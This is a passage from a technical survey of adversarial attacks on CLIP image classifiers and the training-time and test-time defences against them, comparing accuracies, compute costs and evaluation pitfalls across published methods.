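AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks. It counts a picture as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, then shortens them and returns to the best picture so far when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD uses a different loss and pushes the picture towards each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn.
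- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, which may or may not fit within the budget.
- Square Attack changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can expose a defence that merely makes the gradients misleading.

The loss in the second attack is a variant of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For class scores $s_k$, with $s_{(1)}$ the highest and $s_{(3)}$ the third highest, the basic form is

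$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{s_y-\max_{k\neq y}s_k}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}} .$$

The Siamese cat with cosines of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 has a DLR of −0.5. The attack changes the first two cosines to 0.26 and 0.27, which raises the DLR to +0.2. Any positive value means a wrong answer. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither DLR value. Cross-entropy depends on that multiplier and becomes nearly flat when the model is very confident, which can stall an attack. The targeted version of DLR replaces the runner-up with a chosen wrong class and adjusts the denominator. Neither version works with only two classes, so *Robust CLIP* uses just the first attack on PCAM.

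Testing a picture that survives the full sequence of attacks takes about 9,000 units of computation, mostly for the 5,000 random trials in Square Attack, compared with 200 for 100-step PGD. Testing 1,000 such pictures takes about as much computation as one epoch of TeCoA training on all of ImageNet, which helps explain why some researchers run only the first two attacks. The choice of loss matters even in this shorter test. *Robust CLIP* uses the targeted DLR loss, which is stronger than the untargeted version that Mao and colleagues used.

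*TIMA* (Ma, Liu and Cheng, 2024) reports accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack at 1/255, averaged over ten datasets. Undefended CLIP scored 6.51% under ten-step PGD and 0.84% under AutoAttack. On STL-10, a set of everyday objects, its accuracy fell from 35.40% to 2.93%. TeCoA lost less than one point on average from PGD to AutoAttack, whereas PMG-AFT lost 14 points in its own paper's tests. The gap varies too much between models for a defender to estimate the AutoAttack result by subtracting a fixed amount from the PGD result.

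### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of datasets

Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack belong in the same table because a method can rank high on one and low on the other. In Waseda and colleagues' comparison of five methods, TGA-ZSR, which preserves attention maps, had the second-highest average accuracy on clean images after training on ImageNet (51.1%) but the lowest under AutoAttack at 4/255 (10.3%).

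Clean accuracy can also reveal a faulty test. TGA-ZSR scored 0.2% on clean EuroSAT pictures, where guessing would score about 10%. It scored 15.1% on Caltech101 but 83.9% on Caltech256, a similar dataset. A mismatch between pictures and class names would probably explain these scores better than a weakness in the model. Without EuroSAT and Caltech101, TGA-ZSR still scores well below TeCoA, at 11.0% compared with 20.7%.

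An average can hide datasets on which the defence fails. Under attack, TGA-ZSR scored below 1% on six of the 16 datasets, and STL-10, at 54.4%, accounted for a third of its average.

The choice of test datasets can affect how robust a model appears more than the choice of defence does. In *Robust CLIP*, TeCoA trained and tested at 4/255 averages 53.3% accuracy on STL-10, Caltech101, OxfordPets and two variants of ImageNet, all of which resemble the training data. The same model averages 9.2% on cars, aircraft, flowers, textures and satellite images.

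### Training settings can outweigh methods

To check that its comparison was fair to TeCoA, *Robust CLIP* compares Mao and colleagues' published model with one its own team trained. Both use ViT-B/32, the TeCoA loss and a budget of 1/255. The published model was trained for ten epochs against a two-step attack, while the new one was trained for two epochs against a ten-step attack, using the AdamW optimiser and a low learning rate. "Other 13" in the table is the average over datasets outside the training set.

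| Model | Clean, ImageNet | Robust at 1/255, ImageNet | Clean, other 13 | Robust at 1/255, other 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, published model | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% |
| FARE | 62.1% | 32.9% | 60.5% | 38.0% |

With the loss unchanged, the new settings raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 15.7 points and robust accuracy by 17.4. For comparison, AGFT beat TeCoA by less than six points under AutoAttack in Cui and colleagues' tests. The new settings also used less computation, with 46 units per training image over the whole run compared with 70 for the original settings.

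The better settings helped TeCoA fit ImageNet but did not change its robust accuracy on the other datasets. A new method may therefore beat an old baseline on ImageNet because it was better tuned, which is another reason to judge methods on other datasets.

The FARE result is also some evidence that training without labels needs more attack steps. In Xing and colleagues' two-step comparison, FARE was 11 points less robust than TeCoA outside ImageNet. Here, with ten steps but the same encoder, training dataset and budget, the two are level. Other settings differ between the studies, but the comparison makes the number of steps a more likely explanation for FARE's weak results elsewhere.

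The learning rate matters too. *Robust CLIP* reports that raising it tenfold for FARE at 4/255 increased robust accuracy on ImageNet from 14.8% to 20.2% but lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Two papers that use different learning rates could therefore appear to show a difference between methods that actually comes from the learning rate.

### Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet

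Some researchers train on ImageNet and others on Tiny-ImageNet, whose 100,000 images are only 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarging them to 224 by 224 pixels adds no detail, so each ViT-B/32 patch covers an area about nine pixels wide in the original.

Ma, Liu and Cheng trained the same methods on both datasets. The table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255. Their own method, TIMA, trains the model to separate classes more widely. The average covers the eight test datasets other than ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet.

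| Test dataset | TeCoA, Tiny-ImageNet | TIMA, Tiny-ImageNet | TeCoA, ImageNet | TIMA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxfordPets | 29.8% | 38.9% | 62.3% | 67.9% |
| Food101 | 9.6% | 14.2% | 28.2% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 54.9% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 65.4% |
| EuroSAT | 15.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Average of eight | 29.9% | 32.5% | 42.2% | 46.3% |

Replacing TeCoA with TIMA adds 2.6 points when training on Tiny-ImageNet and 4.1 on ImageNet, but training on ImageNet instead of Tiny-ImageNet adds 12 to 14. TeCoA trained on ImageNet beats TIMA trained on Tiny-ImageNet by almost ten points. The number of epochs and the batch size also differed between the two datasets, so the images may not account for the whole gap.

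The larger dataset helps more when the test images resemble ImageNet, which includes more than a hundred dog breeds. TeCoA's accuracy doubles on OxfordPets but stays the same on satellite images.

Comparisons across papers are unreliable when the training data, attack and perturbation budget differ. Yu and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet and found TGA-ZSR almost ten points more robust than PMG-AFT under PGD at 1/255. Waseda and colleagues trained both on ImageNet and found TGA-ZSR 13 points less robust under AutoAttack at 4/255. Because all three conditions changed, these results don't show which change reversed the ranking, and neither ranking can be assumed to hold in the other setting.

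Test-time defences usually appear in the same tables as adversarially fine-tuned models, and their lead will be larger over a weak baseline than over a well-trained one. *ATAC*, by Su and Balogh, has a weak TeCoA baseline. It averages 9.2% on the 12 datasets that also appear in Waseda and colleagues' study, where TeCoA averages 23.1%, even though *ATAC* used ten-step PGD, normally a weaker attack than AutoAttack. The gap is largest on STL-10 (31.8% compared with 68.6%), almost as large on OxfordPets (3.7% compared with 39.2%) and absent on EuroSAT (10.7% compared with 9.8%). Ma, Liu and Cheng's two TeCoA models also differ widely on OxfordPets but not on EuroSAT, which suggests that the TeCoA model in *ATAC* was trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Its smaller encoder probably also contributes to the gap.

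### Budgets larger than the one in training

Two models can be about equally robust at the perturbation budget they were trained on and differ widely at larger ones. In *Robust CLIP*, FARE and the retrained TeCoA, both trained at 1/255, have robust accuracies of 38.0% and 38.2% at that budget on the 13 other datasets. These fall to 20.1% and 26.6% at 2/255, and to 2.9% and 9.6% at 4/255. A test at 1/255 alone would make FARE look like the better choice, because its clean accuracy is seven points higher.

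Ma, Cheng and colleagues, in the version of *TIMA* that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, explain such losses through the logit margin. For an attacked picture, this is the similarity of the best wrong class minus that of the correct class:

$$\gamma^{\varepsilon}=\max_{k\neq y}s(z^{\varepsilon},t_k)-s(z^{\varepsilon},t_y)$$

A negative margin means a correct answer. They found that the difference between margins at 1/255 and at a larger budget stays fairly stable during training. For a smooth encoder,

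$$\gamma^{\varepsilon_2}-\gamma^{\varepsilon_1}\approx(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1)\,\|\nabla\gamma\|,$$

with an error that can grow with $\varepsilon_2^2-\varepsilon_1^2$. Suppose the Siamese cat has a margin of −0.02 at 1/255 and each further 1/255 adds 0.01 (invented figures). The margin reaches zero at 3/255, and a stronger attack succeeds. If training had lowered the margin at 1/255 to −0.06, the prediction would hold until 7/255. The defender can therefore prepare for larger attacks without training on them, at least while the approximation holds.

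TIMA does this by requiring the correct class to lead by an extra amount in the training loss. It also spreads the text embeddings apart while trying to keep CLIP's original predictions on clean pictures. Ma and colleagues describe the extra lead as larger for classes with similar meanings, but their printed formula makes it smaller. For a class that CLIP might confuse with the correct one, the required lead is $0.1\,(1-s(t_y,t_k))$, where $s(t_y,t_k)$ increases as the two descriptions become more alike. The printed formula may be the better choice, since an image embedding can't be much closer to one of two nearly identical text embeddings than to the other.

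The averages below cover 14 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, on which all the defended models trained at 1/255. The attack is PGD.

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 67.76% | 8.37% | 6.57% |
| TeCoA | 53.81% | 28.00% | 8.35% |
| PMG-AFT | 56.23% | 29.89% | 5.43% |
| TIMA | 59.31% | 32.69% | 21.65% |

TIMA's lead over TeCoA grows from under five points to 13. Most of the improvement seems to come from the extra margin in the loss. On CIFAR10 at 8/255, adding this margin to TeCoA raised accuracy from 7.06% to 31.56%, and the full TIMA method reached 32.45%.

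However, the attack in this test was probably too weak. Undefended CLIP kept 31.43% accuracy on STL-10 at 8/255, while Su and Balogh measured 0.16% for the same version of CLIP at half that budget. Undefended accuracy on food photographs rose from 3.95% at 1/255 to 10.10% at 8/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a thorough attack could not become less effective. Ma and colleagues used ten steps of 1/255 in the earlier version, too few to cross the full range of 16/255. The margins may well help at larger budgets, but 21.65% is likely to be an overestimate. That average also includes four datasets on which TIMA scored below 4%, including aircraft at zero.

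A defender who expects larger attacks can train on them, but the loss of clean accuracy varies between tasks. In *Robust CLIP*, training FARE at 4/255 instead of 2/255 raised its accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 27.9% to 50.7% on OxfordPets and lowered its clean accuracy by four points. On CIFAR10, the same change raised accuracy under attack by less than nine points and lowered clean accuracy by almost 12.

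### Attacks on the text

In most tests, the attacker can change only the picture. This is reasonable when the operator writes the class names, but an image search engine also accepts text from users. Zhou and colleagues, who developed MMCoA, therefore tested three attacks on CLIP. The picture attack was 100-step PGD at 1/255. The text attack, BERT-Attack, used a language model to replace one token of the description, usually in the class name. The joint attack combined the two.

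| Model, trained and tested on ImageNet | Clean | Picture attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 59.16% | 0.79% | 13.65% | 1.80% |
| TeCoA | 63.29% | 41.47% | 15.84% | 11.96% |
| MMCoA | 67.79% | 46.58% | 41.34% | 30.02% |

TeCoA leaves the text encoder unchanged, so it gives almost no protection against attacks that change a word. MMCoA trains both encoders, matching attacked pictures to clean text and clean pictures to attacked text.

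The text attack does more damage when there are more classes. Under attack, undefended CLIP was still 79.74% accurate on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, but only 37.24% on CIFAR100, which has a hundred, and 13.65% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. With many classes, replacing a word is more likely to bring a description close to another class's description. Some replacements may also change the description's meaning so that the original label no longer fits.

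The joint attack could be stronger. It left undefended CLIP with higher accuracy than the picture attack alone did, even though a joint attacker could match the picture attack by leaving the text unchanged. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues computed the two changes separately, so the altered word sometimes offset part of the effect of the altered picture. An attack that optimised both changes together would probably lower all the joint-attack scores.

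MMCoA's advantage also shrinks outside its training dataset. On the 14 other datasets, it averages 21.9% under the joint attack, compared with 20.5% for TeCoA. Against image-only attacks, Zhou and colleagues found TeCoA slightly more robust on these datasets when both models were trained on all of ImageNet. MMCoA is therefore most useful when attackers can change the text and the defender can train on the classes the model will have to recognise.

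## How test-time defences work and what they cost per image

Test-time defences modify the prompt, the image or its embedding, and they add compute to every prediction. As in the training figures, 1 unit of compute is a forward pass of the image encoder, so undefended CLIP uses 1 unit per prediction. Most published tests use an attacker who knows CLIP's weights but not the defence, and the accuracies under attack given here hold only for that attacker.

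### Tuning a prompt on each picture

R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning), which Sheng and colleagues published in 2025, learns a new text prompt for every picture. In the version that Su and Balogh tested, the program

1. makes 64 altered copies of the picture, called views, and embeds them;
2. looks for views on which CLIP's prediction is confident;
3. takes one gradient step on the prompt to make the prediction for each view more confident;
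4. combines the views' predictions, giving more weight to views whose embeddings lie close to those of other views.

R-TPT measures confidence by entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is low when one class has most of the probability. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct class, so R-TPT needs no labels.

Earlier test-time prompt tuning, designed for clean pictures, lowered the entropy of the views' average prediction $\bar p$ instead. The two objectives differ by one term:

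$$H(\bar p)=\frac1n\sum_i H(p_i)+\frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The second sum measures how much the predictions for different views disagree. Suppose the model assigns 90% to Siamese and 10% to Birman for one view of the Siamese cat, and the reverse for another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Lowering the entropy of the average means making the predictions agree, and if the attack still controls the prediction for one view, tuning the prompt may move the others toward it. R-TPT keeps only the first sum, so the predictions can still differ when the weighted vote combines them.

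Su and Balogh point out that views which CLIP misclassifies can also lie close together, and the weighted vote then favours the wrong answer.

The prompt is on the text side, so the image encoder needs 64 forward passes and no backward pass. But the text encoder runs forwards, backwards and forwards again for each class name, which adds about 2 units per class. One prediction therefore takes about 140 units with the 37 breeds in OxfordPets and about 2,100 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

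In Su and Balogh's tests, R-TPT lowered clean accuracy by about two points on average, but accuracy rose from 52.0% to 61.8% on photographs of cars and fell from 42.6% to 21.8% on satellite images.

### TAPT and the training it starts from

TAPT tunes prompts in the image encoder, and in two of its three versions in the text encoder as well. It makes 63 random crops and flips, adds the original picture, and keeps the tenth of the views with the most confident predictions. It then takes one gradient step to lower

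$$L=H(\bar p)+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}} .$$

The first term is the older objective, the entropy of the average prediction. The other two compare the views with stored statistics from ImageNet. For an encoder with $M$ layers,

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\Big(\|\mu_l-\mu_l^{\text{adv}}\|_1+\|\sigma_l^2-\sigma_{l,\text{adv}}^2\|_1\Big),$$

where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the mean and variance of the views' embeddings at layer $l$. The stored values come from embedding ImageNet with an adversarially trained prompt. $L_{\text{clean}}$ has the same form, but its stored values come from a prompt trained on clean pictures. With $\alpha=0.5$, the two count equally.

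After each prediction, the program resets the prompt to its starting point. *TAPT* reports that resetting only after every 32 images raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 49.9% to 51.6% but lowered it on ten other datasets from 47.9% to 44.5%. Without resets, robust accuracy fell to 0.5% on ImageNet and 3.8% on the other datasets. The paper recommends resetting after every image, partly because an attacker could otherwise use a series of images to corrupt the prompt for later users.

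TAPT starts from prompts that have already been adversarially tuned on ImageNet for 100 epochs. Both the algorithm and the experimental settings include this step, although one passage in the paper suggests that TAPT takes only statistics from ImageNet. TAPT therefore needs ImageNet's labels, but no labels for the user's task.

TAPT also still needs some training computation at an earlier stage. The fixed prompts that the paper uses as baselines, which are TAPT with zero tuning steps, were trained on 16 pictures per class, or 16,000 in total. A hundred epochs with a two-step attack take about 10 million units in the image encoder. If the prompt includes text, training also runs the text encoder forwards and backwards on 1,000 class names for every batch of 32 pictures, which brings the total to nearly 80 million. By comparison, ten epochs of TeCoA fine-tuning on all of ImageNet take about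 90 million.

The tuning step still accounts for most of the accuracy under attack in these tests. With separate visual and text prompts on ViT-B/32, the fixed prompts averaged 11.0% under AutoAttack at 1/255, and one tuning step on each image raised this to 49.0%. A first stage that is shorter or uses less compute might therefore be enough, though the comparison doesn't include one.

Each prediction takes 64 forward passes to score the views, about six backward passes for the views that remain, and a final forward pass, for a total of about 71 passes. If the program sends all 64 views through the backward pass, the total rises to 129. The measured extra time was 0.095 seconds per image for visual prompts alone and about 0.166 seconds with text prompts, which require the text encoder to run again.

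On clean images, TAPT was on average 0.8 to 10.4 points more accurate than the fixed adversarial prompts, depending on the design. The comparison leaves out undefended CLIP, so it measures how much accuracy the tuning step recovers but not how much the whole defence loses.

*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces TAPT's single prompt with a bank of "expert" prompts, which a small routing network mixes differently for each image. Two extra loss terms keep the experts distinct and all of them in use. Like TAPT, TAME starts with adversarial prompt tuning on a public dataset, so it moves the training computation in the same way, but with several prompts to train instead of one. The gain looks small. Under AutoAttack, TAME reaches 54.1% with ViT-B/16 and 49.1% with ViT-B/32, compared with 53.8% and 49.0% calculated from TAPT's published figures.

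### Counterattacking the picture

Test-time counterattacks (TTC) change the picture instead. The method grew out of an odd property of attacked pictures, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. They added random noise $n$ to a picture and measured how far its embedding moved, relative to its length:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

Weak noise moved an attacked picture's embedding less than a clean picture's, while strong noise moved the attacked picture's embedding disproportionately far. This pattern appeared in samples of 100 pictures from each of 16 datasets.

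Their explanation starts from the approximation $f(x+n)\approx f(x)+Jn$ for small noise, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels. An attack follows the direction in which the encoder responds most strongly, they argue, and random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. This can't be the whole story, because random noise has an equally tiny component in any single direction at a clean picture. For uniform noise of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel value,

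$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|^2=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\,\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared derivatives. The drift therefore measures the encoder's total sensitivity, whatever the direction. False stability means that the attack has moved the picture to a place where the encoder is less sensitive overall. Why attacks end up in such places remains unexplained, but the defence only needs the pattern to hold.

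TTC uses it as follows:

1. Embed the picture and keep the result as an anchor.
2. Add random noise of up to 4/255, embed the noisy picture and compute $\tau$.
3. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the picture as clean and classify the noisy version.
4. Otherwise, start from that noise and take $N$ steps of PGD to move the embedding as far as possible from the anchor.
5. Average the perturbations from all the steps, add the result to the picture and classify it.

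The average weights step $j$ in proportion to $e^{2j}$, so later steps count more. With two steps, the starting noise gets 1.6% of the weight, the first step 11.7% and the second 86.7%.

The counterattack maximises a distance between embeddings, as the attack in FARE's training does, so it needs no label but also has no particular target. Su and Balogh object that moving away from the wrong class does not necessarily mean moving towards the right one.

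The counterattack can use a larger perturbation budget than the attack because the defender alters a copy that only the model will process, while the attacker has to keep the change invisible to people. Xing and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 against attacks of 1/255. In practice, the damage to clean pictures that fail the stability check limits how large the budget can be.

That damage grows with the number of steps. Across 16 datasets, two steps lowered average clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%, and five steps lowered it to 56.0%. On ImageNet, five steps reduced it from 59.7% to 34.0%. Five steps work better against attacks of 4/255, but the defender doesn't know in advance how strong an attack will be. Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps.

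The threshold in step 3 has a similar effect. These are averages with two steps, under attacks of 1/255:

| Threshold for $\tau$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.5% | 18.1% |
| 0.2 | 59.8% | 39.2% |
| 0.3 | 54.2% | 43.9% |
| 0.4 | 47.8% | 44.5% |

Xing and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 from the behaviour of clean pictures. Computing $\tau$ requires no labels, so a defender could set the threshold from a sample of ordinary pictures.

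An image that passes the check takes 2 units, because the program can reuse the noisy image's embedding for the prediction. With $N$ steps, an image that fails takes $2N+2$ units: one for the anchor, $N$ for the forward passes, $N$ for the backward passes, and one for the final prediction. That is 6 units with two steps and 12 with five.

TTC also works on an adversarially fine-tuned encoder, but fine-tuning makes the encoder so insensitive to noise that its own $\tau$ is no longer informative. Xing and colleagues kept the original encoder for the stability check, so the defender has to store both encoders.

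Two older defences, Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense, were adapted to CLIP for comparison with TTC. Anti-adversary changes the image to strengthen the class that CLIP already predicts, which is usually the wrong one after a successful attack. Hedge Defense raises the loss for all classes at once and takes 20 steps, or about 41 units. Robust accuracy at 1/255 was 12.0% with Anti-adversary, 13.8% with Hedge Defense and 39.2% with TTC. Both older defences also lost more clean accuracy than TTC.

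### Correcting the embedding

The image encoder accounts for almost all the computation in the methods above, apart from text prompts. A defence that works on the finished embedding can avoid most of that computation, provided there is a way to determine which direction to move the embedding.

CLIPure, another method from 2025, approaches this as a question of probability. Su and Balogh describe it as a framework of stochastic differential equations, which model gradual random change, that links attack and purification. In this view, an attack moves an embedding from a region where embeddings are likely to one where they are unlikely, and purification reverses the movement. In its simplest form, a purification step follows the gradient of the log-probability:

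$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\log p(z)$$

Here $z$ is the embedding and $\eta$ the step size. The difficulty lies in estimating $p(z)$. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned how embeddings are distributed. CLIPure-Cos replaces it with a cosine similarity. If $a$ is the vector used for comparison, the gradient is

$$\nabla_z\cos(z,a)=\frac{1}{\|z\|}\left(\frac{a}{\|a\|}-\cos(z,a)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}\right).$$

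The program can compute this from two lists of 512 numbers without running the encoder again. The backward step stops at the embedding, so the total stays close to 1 unit.

ATAC gets its direction from the picture itself. An attack is fitted to exact pixel positions, and flipping or rotating the picture weakens it. Su and Balogh therefore embed the picture $x$ and five altered views $x_i$: a horizontal flip and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees each way. The drifts and their average are

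$$d_i=f(x_i)-f(x),\qquad \bar d=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i .$$

The five drifts should point in different directions if the image is clean, and all point back towards the original meaning if it is attacked. ATAC measures their agreement as the average cosine between $d_i$ and $\bar d$. If this exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces the embedding with $f(x)+7\bar d$. Otherwise, it leaves the embedding unchanged.

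The formula and pseudocode in the paper have the opposite sign to the formulas here. They subtract each view from the original and then add seven times the average difference, which would push the embedding further from the views. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's text describes reversing the attack, so the formulas here follow the text.

For drifts of equal length whose pairwise cosines all equal $\rho$, the agreement score is $\sqrt{(1+4\rho)/5}$. Five perpendicular drifts would score 0.45. The threshold of 0.85 is fairly strict, since it requires a pairwise cosine of about 0.65. Lowering it to 0.7 made ATAC apply its correction to so many clean pictures that clean accuracy became extremely low. The step size of 7 matters much less because ATAC rescales the result to length 1, so once the step is large, the result depends mostly on the direction of $\bar d$.

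The choice of views matters more than their number. On five datasets, under attacks of 4/255, the standard five views gave 76.6% robust accuracy. Ten flips and rotations gave 66.4% and took almost twice the compute. Five random colour changes gave 2.7%.

ATAC works partly because ordinary attacks push the embedding much further than necessary, and a smaller push leaves a less consistent drift. When Su and Balogh stopped PGD as soon as CLIP gave a wrong answer, ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets fell from 81.4% to 54.1%, although the shorter attack was just as effective against undefended CLIP.

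ATAC takes six forward passes and no backward pass per prediction. It uses no training data, but Su and Balogh chose 0.85 by comparing clean and robust accuracy on 2,000 images from each of six test datasets. That comparison requires labels and adversarial images, although the finished defence does not. Average clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 60.2% in the tests at 4/255, but only to 61.4% in the tests at 1/255. Attack size can't affect clean images and the five views are fixed, so some setting probably differed between the two tests.

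### Adjusting the correction to the attack

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, address the problem that TTC has with the number of steps: one fixed correction is too strong for some attacks and too weak for others. Their method estimates the right strength for each picture from two noise tests. With $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$ as the drift of the embedding under noise of scale 0.02 and 0.05,

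$$r=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}} .$$

The stronger noise is 2.5 times the weaker, so $r$ would be about 1.5 if embeddings moved in proportion to the noise. For most clean pictures that CLIP classifies correctly, $r$ is below 0.35, so their embeddings move only a little further under the stronger noise. In an attacked picture, false stability keeps $d_{\text{low}}$ small, which raises $r$. On average, $r$ increases with the attack budget.

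ReACT-CLIP then makes ten noisy copies of the picture, with noise of scale

$$\sigma=0.03+0.042\,r .$$

The method averages their embeddings to get an anchor, then moves the picture's embedding through the anchor to a point the same distance beyond it. A picture with $r=0.3$ gets noise of scale 0.043, and one with $r=2$ gets 0.114.

Weakly attacked pictures are hard to distinguish from clean ones by $r$ alone, so the method also applies a mild random distortion and measures how much the class probabilities change. It measures this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence, and corrects the embedding only if the sum of $r$ and this divergence is at least 0.7. Among pictures that CLIP classifies correctly, this rule leaves 95.4% of clean ones unchanged and detects 93.2% of those attacked at 1/255. With $r$ alone and a threshold of 0.35, the corresponding figures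 were 74.2% and 85.2%.

Adjusting the noise scale helps much more against strong attacks than against weak ones. With a fixed scale and a gate based on $r$ alone, average accuracy on 12 datasets was 47.4% at 1/255 and 10.6% at 16/255. Adjusting the scale raised these to 53.8% and 60.5%. The full method lowers clean accuracy from 66.5% to 65.4%.

Deciding whether to correct a picture takes four forward passes: one on the original, two for noise tests and one on the distorted copy. Correction adds ten, for a total of 14. Few clean pictures need correction, so they average about 4.5 passes.

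Malik and colleagues describe the method as training-free, and it does leave CLIP unchanged. But they used attacked images to set the two numbers in the formula for $\sigma$. They ran PGD on Caltech256 at four budgets, chose the noise scale with the highest accuracy at each one, and fitted a line through the four results. Measuring accuracy takes labels, so ReACT-CLIP uses labelled adversarial data too, though only to set these two numbers. Caltech256 is also one of the 12 test datasets. They chose the threshold of 0.7 by comparing accuracies averaged over all 12, but this choice matters less because any value from 0.6 to 0.9 kept clean accuracy between 64.5% and 66.2%.

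### Measured time and memory

Su and Balogh timed three of these defences on 1,000 images using one RTX A6000 GPU. The times are averages over six datasets. The clean accuracies are averages over 13, with TTC set to five steps.

| Defence | Image passes (forward + backward) | Time for 1,000 pictures | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 0 | 3.6 s | 62.6% |
| ATAC | 6 + 0 | 18.4 s | 60.2% |
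| TTC | 2 + 0 or 7 + 5 | 20.7 s | 58.7% |
| R-TPT | 64 + 0, plus text | 916.3 s | 60.4% |

ATAC took 5.1 times as long as undefended CLIP, close to the sixfold increase in passes. TTC took 5.7 times as long, between the 2 units for a picture that passes its check and the 12 for one that fails. R-TPT took about 250 times as long, similar to the 268 units estimated by counting passes for a task with 100 classes. The agreement may be partly luck, since reading and resizing pictures also takes time and the time for undefended CLIP varied considerably between datasets.

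TAPT adds 0.095 to 0.166 seconds per picture, which would be 95 to 166 seconds for 1,000 pictures. That is well below R-TPT's time, but *TAPT* reports experiments on an A100, a faster GPU, so the difference between the methods is probably smaller than it looks.

The delay for a single picture also depends on whether the passes can run at the same time. ATAC can embed its six pictures as one batch, while TTC has to finish each step before it starts the next. ReACT-CLIP needs two rounds, because its noise tests determine the noise for the ten copies. TTC and ReACT-CLIP also take longer on attacked pictures than on clean ones, so someone who sends many attacked pictures can slow the service down even if the defence classifies them all correctly.

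Memory use depends mainly on the backward pass, which needs the stored outputs of every layer. ATAC and ReACT-CLIP don't store these outputs. For one picture in ViT-B/32, one copy of the tokens at each of the 12 layers takes about 1.8 MB, and backpropagation stores several such copies. TTC needs little extra memory because it backpropagates through one picture at a time. Tuning a text prompt needs much more, because the text encoder's outputs must be kept for every class. At 77 tokens of 512 numbers per class name, one copy takes about 1.9 MB per class, or 1.9 GB for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

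## Choosing between training-time and test-time defence

Critics of training-time defence say that it has to be repeated for every new model and leaves a model that generalises worse than the original CLIP. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, argue that its reliance on labelled task data limits how far it can scale. Su and Balogh call it "prohibitively costly" for models as large as CLIP. Xing and colleagues object that it overfits the training data and lowers accuracy on clean images. All three papers propose a test-time defence instead.

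### Labelled data

None of the trained models in Kim and Um's own comparison needed labelled images from the task, so the complaint about labels doesn't apply to them. The models are TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE encoders fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet and tested on five other datasets. FARE doesn't use labels, and TeCoA and PMG-AFT use labels that already exist.

Annotation becomes a real expense when the task's images are so unlike ImageNet that robustness doesn't carry over. TeCoA keeps only 12.0% accuracy on attacked satellite images in Fu and Zhang's table, and 14.7% in Ma, Liu and Cheng's tests, after training on all of ImageNet. Training on labelled images from the task seems to help. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, APT trained on satellite images kept about 25% accuracy against attacks four times as large, although that score is somewhat doubtful. One person could label 160 images, sixteen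 for each of EuroSAT's ten classes, in an afternoon. Tissue samples that only a pathologist can read would cost far more to label.

Test-time defences also perform poorly on such images. At 4/255, Kim and Um's method, MAC, was 11.4% accurate on satellite images, and R-TPT was 5.2% accurate. Kim and Um acknowledge that the altered views MAC relies on suit ordinary photographs, and that medical or satellite images may need different ones.

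Some test-time defences also use labelled data during preparation. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its defence, BaP, from 1,000 ImageNet pictures and adversarial versions made with PGD, which normally needs the correct class. Su and Balogh used labelled pictures to set ATAC's threshold, and Malik and colleagues did the same for ReACT-CLIP's noise scale. A defender also needs labelled pictures from the task to test whether any defence works on it.

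### Computation, new models and lost accuracy

Fine-tuning is computationally practical for the version of CLIP that most of these papers use. Based on Cui and colleagues' timings, ten epochs of TeCoA on ImageNet take 7.8 GPU-hours with ViT-B/32. ViT-L/14 needs about 19 times as much computation per pass, so the same training would take roughly 150 GPU-hours, or six days on one GPU. The objection that training-time defences require too much computation applies much better to adversarial pre-training such as ΔCLIP's.

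Training-time defences need a new training run for each new encoder. Test-time defences are easier to move between encoders, but their settings may not suit the new one. When Wang and colleagues ran TTC with its original settings on ViT-B/16, average clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.0%. On ViT-B/32, for which Xing and colleagues chose those settings, the loss was less than two points. TTC was also less robust on ViT-B/16, at 24.5% compared with 39.2% on ViT-B/32. TAPT needs stored statistics for its encoder, so Kim and Um had to test it on ViT-B/16, the only encoder for which its developers had published them.

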